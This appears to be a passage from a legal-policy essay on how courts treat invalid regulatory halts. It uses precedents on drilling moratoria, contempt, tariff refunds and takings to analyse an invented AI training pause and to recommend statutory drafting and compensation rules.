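The US government's halt to deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill was blocked in court within four weeks, but the companies that won gained almost nothing. The Interior Secretary's order of 28 May 2010 stopped work on 33 wells in the Gulf of Mexico and blocked permits for new ones in water deeper than 500 feet. Hornbeck, whose vessels supplied nearly all the operators of those wells, sued along with about 40 others. The department had claimed that seven experts reviewed its safety recommendations, but five of them had never reviewed or agreed to the six-month halt. On 22 June a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the order, finding that the department had probably failed to justify it properly.

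The Secretary announced the same day that he would issue another moratorium. On 12 July he replaced the original order with a new one of the same scope, with fuller reasons and more evidence. Companies had little reason to restart their rigs in between. At a meeting six days after the injunction, an official told the industry that a second moratorium was coming, and a lawyer for a drilling company took this as a signal not to spend money on resuming.

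The trial judge held the department in contempt of court and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs. An appeals court reversed this two to one in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013). Judge Leslie Southwick explained that the injunction only stopped the department from enforcing the May order, so issuing an identical order did not breach the injunction. He added that the case would have been very different if the trial judge had blocked the halt because the department lacked the power to impose it. The dissenting judge, Jennifer Elrod, feared that the decision would encourage people to find clever ways around court orders.

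An AI developer that defeated a pause because the department's reasoning was poor might therefore be free of it for only a few weeks. Challenging the department's power to impose any pause at all would be safer, if the developer has a good argument.

In 2011 the government gave companies up to an extra year on deepwater leases that the halt had affected. An offshore lease normally lapses if the company does not start a well within a set number of years, so the extension restored the time they had lost, at little cost to the Treasury. It did not help Hornbeck, which owned boats rather than leases. A similar extension during an AI pause would help a company with a federal permit or a lease on federal land, but not a company whose loss was the rent it had paid for idle chips.

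### Punishing someone who disobeyed an invalid pause

Whether a government can punish disobedience to an invalid order depends largely on who gave the order. In April 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers planned to march in Birmingham, Alabama, where a city ordinance required a permit. A state judge ordered them not to march without one, but they marched anyway, without first asking a court to lift the order. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold their sentences of five days in jail and a $50 fine. The majority accepted that the ordinance might be unconstitutional, but held that people must obey a judge's order until a court sets it aside. This rule does not cover plainly invalid orders or orders from courts without jurisdiction.

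Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Court overturned the conviction of one of the ministers, Fred Shuttlesworth, for breaking the ordinance itself during one of the same marches. He had been right about the ordinance, but his punishment for disobeying the judge still stood.

English law also lets people disobey an invalid regulation at their own risk. In 1995 Peter Boddington smoked on a train to Brighton after the railway company had banned smoking throughout its trains. At his trial, he argued that the company had no power to impose a complete ban. The House of Lords held in *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1999) that a defendant could use this argument in a criminal court without first bringing a separate case against the company. But the ban was lawful, so his conviction stood. A developer that trained through a pause because its lawyers thought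 the pause was invalid would take the same risk, but could face prison terms instead of a small fine.

A legislature can remove this defence. During the Second World War, Congress gave people 60 days to challenge price controls before a special court. Albert Yakus, a meat dealer in Boston, did not use this procedure and was later convicted of selling beef above the price limit. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court held that he could not argue at his trial that the limit was invalid.

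The European Commission had to withdraw a fine for breaching a merger standstill because it had no jurisdiction over the merger. In August 2021 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, bought Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer, while the Commission was still reviewing the purchase. Grail had no sales in Europe, but the Commission had accepted the case at the request of national authorities. It prohibited the purchase in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for breaching the standstill. In September 2024 the European Court of Justice held that the Commission had no power to review the purchase, because the authorities that asked for the review could not have examined it under their own laws. The Commission then withdrew its decisions and the fine, but Illumina, which was also fighting regulators in the United States, had already given up Grail and did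 not get it back.

### Emergency powers and $166 billion in refunds

A President who wanted to pause AI without asking Congress might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Carter used against Iran. In 2025 President Trump relied on its power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Supreme Court held by six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that this power does not include tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices added that a President needs clear authorisation from Congress for a power of such economic importance, even in an emergency. The other three justices in the majority thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case.

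A pause fits the statute's wording better than a tariff does, because the President may "nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" certain transactions. But the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the emergency must come mainly from abroad. The government could cite a developer's foreign shareholders or customers to show a foreign interest. Even so, after *Learning Resources*, a judge would probably doubt that a 1977 law on foreign threats lets a President stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

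The Supreme Court did not decide what should happen to the roughly $166 billion that more than 330,000 importers had already paid in tariffs. Reed Smith's *SCOTUS strikes down IEEPA tariffs, leaves refund question open* explains that this fell to the Court of International Trade. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that Judge Richard Eaton ruled in March that every importer should get its money back, while the government wants to pay only those who sued. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* says Eaton ordered customs in July to reopen files it had treated as finally closed, but only for the importers in about 3,700 lawsuits. On 8 October the court allowed a class action for the rest, and the government has until 9 December to respond to a request that it pay everyone in the class.

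By 5 November customs had accepted refund claims for $138.3 billion and sent $128.4 billion of that to the Treasury for payment, according to *Zollrückerstattung* (2026). The money goes to the importer that paid the duty. Shoppers who paid higher prices because of the duty get nothing from the government, and Money Talks News' *Importers Have Been Refunded Most of $166 Billion in Unlawful Tariffs* reports that some are suing retailers such as Costco and Amazon.

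The importers have done far better than E.ON or Hornbeck because the Treasury received their money and can return it. Most of the losses a pause causes, such as rent for idle machines, bring the government no money. If a pause law charged developers a fee to apply for an exemption and a court later struck the law down, the developers could probably recover the fee but not the rent.

After the ruling, Trump imposed a temporary 10% tariff under another statute. Mondaq reports that the trade court held it unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended the judgment, and the tariff expired in July at the end of its 150-day term. A 180-day pause could also expire before the courts made a final ruling on it.

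### When a lawful pause costs the state money

Under the US Constitution, the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. A builder with no vested right to finish a project may still seek compensation. In the early 1980s a planning agency stopped building on many plots around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to keep the lake clear. The owners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Supreme Court disagreed by six to three in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). It held that a court must consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of restriction the government imposed. The majority worried that officials who had to pay for every delay would rush their plans. But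 it also suggested that courts should be sceptical of a moratorium lasting more than a year.

An older case is closer to an AI pause. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered American gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to mining copper and other metals needed for the war. The order kept the mines closed for almost three years. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. The German judges reasoned similarly about the reactors. On this reasoning, a developer whose chips stood idle for 180 days would have a weak claim. Its claim would be much stronger if officials took over the chips to run their own tests.

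The government is more likely to have to pay when it blocks a right that it sold. In 1981 two oil companies paid about $156 million for leases off North Carolina. The law at the time required the Interior Department to approve an exploration plan within 30 days if the plan met certain conditions. In 1990 Congress barred the department from approving any such plan for at least 13 months. The Supreme Court held in *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast v. United States* (2000) that the government had broken its contracts and had to return the $156 million. The companies could recover the money even though they might never have got permission to drill, because they were asking for a refund and not for lost profits.

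Suppose the Department of Energy leases federal land to a company for a data centre, takes $200 million in advance, and promises to decide on the building plans within 30 days. If Congress then passed the moratorium in S. 4214, the company would rely on *Mobil Oil* to recover its payment. The government would answer that it is not usually liable on its contracts for the effects of a general law, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). The company's case would be weaker than the oil companies' because S. 4214 would apply nationwide, while the 1990 statute concerned drilling off North Carolina. A refund clause in the lease would avoid the argument.

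### If a court strikes down the pause on 1 July

In the invented example, suppose a court rules on 1 July 2027, 122 days into the pause, that the pause was invalid from the start. Prosecutors could no longer punish the developer for training during the pause, and the authority could not charge it for acting early. The licence of 1 June would bind both sides, so the customer would owe $50 million.

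The result would be different if the authority had discovered the run and obtained an injunction on 15 April. By continuing until 20 May, the developer would have disobeyed a court order, and under *Walker* a court could still punish it after the pause was struck down. The court could only penalize past disobedience, though, because the Supreme Court indicated in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947) that compensation for the other side is not owed if the injunction was wrongly issued. An authority that doubts its pause will be upheld therefore has a good reason to seek an injunction as soon as it learns of a breach.

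Now suppose that a rival with an identical run and the same monthly rent obeyed the pause.

| | Developer that resumed on 10 April | Rival that obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Time with idle machines | 40 days | 122 days |
| Rent for that time | About $130 million | About $400 million |
| Date it finishes the model | 20 May | 10 August |
| Punishment | None, unless it disobeyed a judge | None |

The rival has lost 82 days and about $270 million more than the company that broke the rules, and would struggle to recover any of it. The owner of the machines can usually keep the rent, because the pause did not end the rental contract. The US statute that allows negligence suits against the federal government excludes claims over officials' careful enforcement of a statute or regulation, "whether or not such statute or regulation be valid". A German court applying the rule that defeated E.ON would ask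 why the rival had not sued in March.

The rival could be even worse off if the court objected only to how a department had imposed the pause. American judges sometimes leave a flawed order in force while officials correct it. If that happened, the rival could not resume training. If the judge cancelled the order instead, the department could replace it with a better one, as the Interior Department did in 2010. If the new order came on 21 July, the rival would have to stop again with 20 days of training left. The new order could forbid further licences of the developer's model, but the Constitution would prevent it from retroactively making the April training a crime.

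No court ruling could restore a deleted model. If the authority had made the developer erase its finished model and all its checkpoints in June, the developer would have spent $1 billion for nothing. The authority should therefore keep a sealed copy until the courts have decided whether the pause is valid.

### What a drafter can do

Congress should impose the pause in the statute itself and say which official may extend it and on what findings. It should also define the forbidden work by something officials can count, such as the number of computing operations. An official who can act only on a suspicion of danger may have to produce evidence of danger for each model, which Hesse could not do for even one reactor.

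A statute that applies to everybody does not require a hearing for each company, but an order against one developer generally does. Holding the hearing before the order would give the developer time to finish its training run or send the weights abroad. The official could issue the order first and hold the hearing within seven days. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court approved a similar system for mines that posed an immediate danger. The official who holds the hearing must have the power to change the decision, or the developer will have the same complaint as RWE.

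Courts can work quickly when a statute has a deadline. The 2024 law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it sent all challenges straight to one appeals court, and the Supreme Court ruled two days before the ban was due to begin. A pause law could send challenges to the same court and set a 45-day target for a decision. The pause should stay in force meanwhile unless a judge suspends it. If lawsuits suspended the pause automatically, as they often do with official orders in Germany, any developer could continue training by filing one on the first day.

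The law should also require companies to object promptly, perhaps within 30 days, so that they cannot stay silent and then claim compensation three years later. But making each of them sue would be wasteful. Only about 7,000 of the 330,000 importers went to court over the tariffs, according to Money Talks News, and most of the others presumably had too little at stake to hire a lawyer. One lawsuit could protect every company that files a short notice with an estimate of its losses. The government would then know early what it might owe. Companies should be able to raise facts that emerge later, because Hornbeck could hardly have known on the first day that five of the experts had never approved the halt.

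Compensation should depend on why the pause was unlawful. If the government had no power to impose it, or no good grounds, the state should reimburse companies that obeyed for the net cost of their idle machines and staff, but not for lost profits. If the rival could have sublet its machines at half price, it would receive about $200 million towards its rent. If the only fault was a missing hearing or poor reasoning, and a lawful order would have stopped the same work, the state should pay only the company's legal costs.

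A lawful pause of 180 days should not require compensation, though the government should extend any leases and permits that lose time because of it. If Congress prolongs the pause beyond a year, the case for sharing the cost of idle machines is much stronger, particularly for small companies that cannot use them for anything else.

The main objection to a compensation rule is that it could make officials too cautious. With twelve developers in the rival's position, an unlawful pause would cost the state about $2.4 billion, and an official who feared that bill might hesitate to stop a dangerous run. But without compensation, a company that doubts whether the pause is valid has a strong financial reason to ignore it. For the rival, waiting would cost $270 million more than breaking the law. A right to payment lets such a company stop its machines and challenge the pause in court instead. The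 developer that resumed on 10 April should receive nothing for its 40 idle days, because paying it would reward companies for guessing correctly that a court would strike the pause down.
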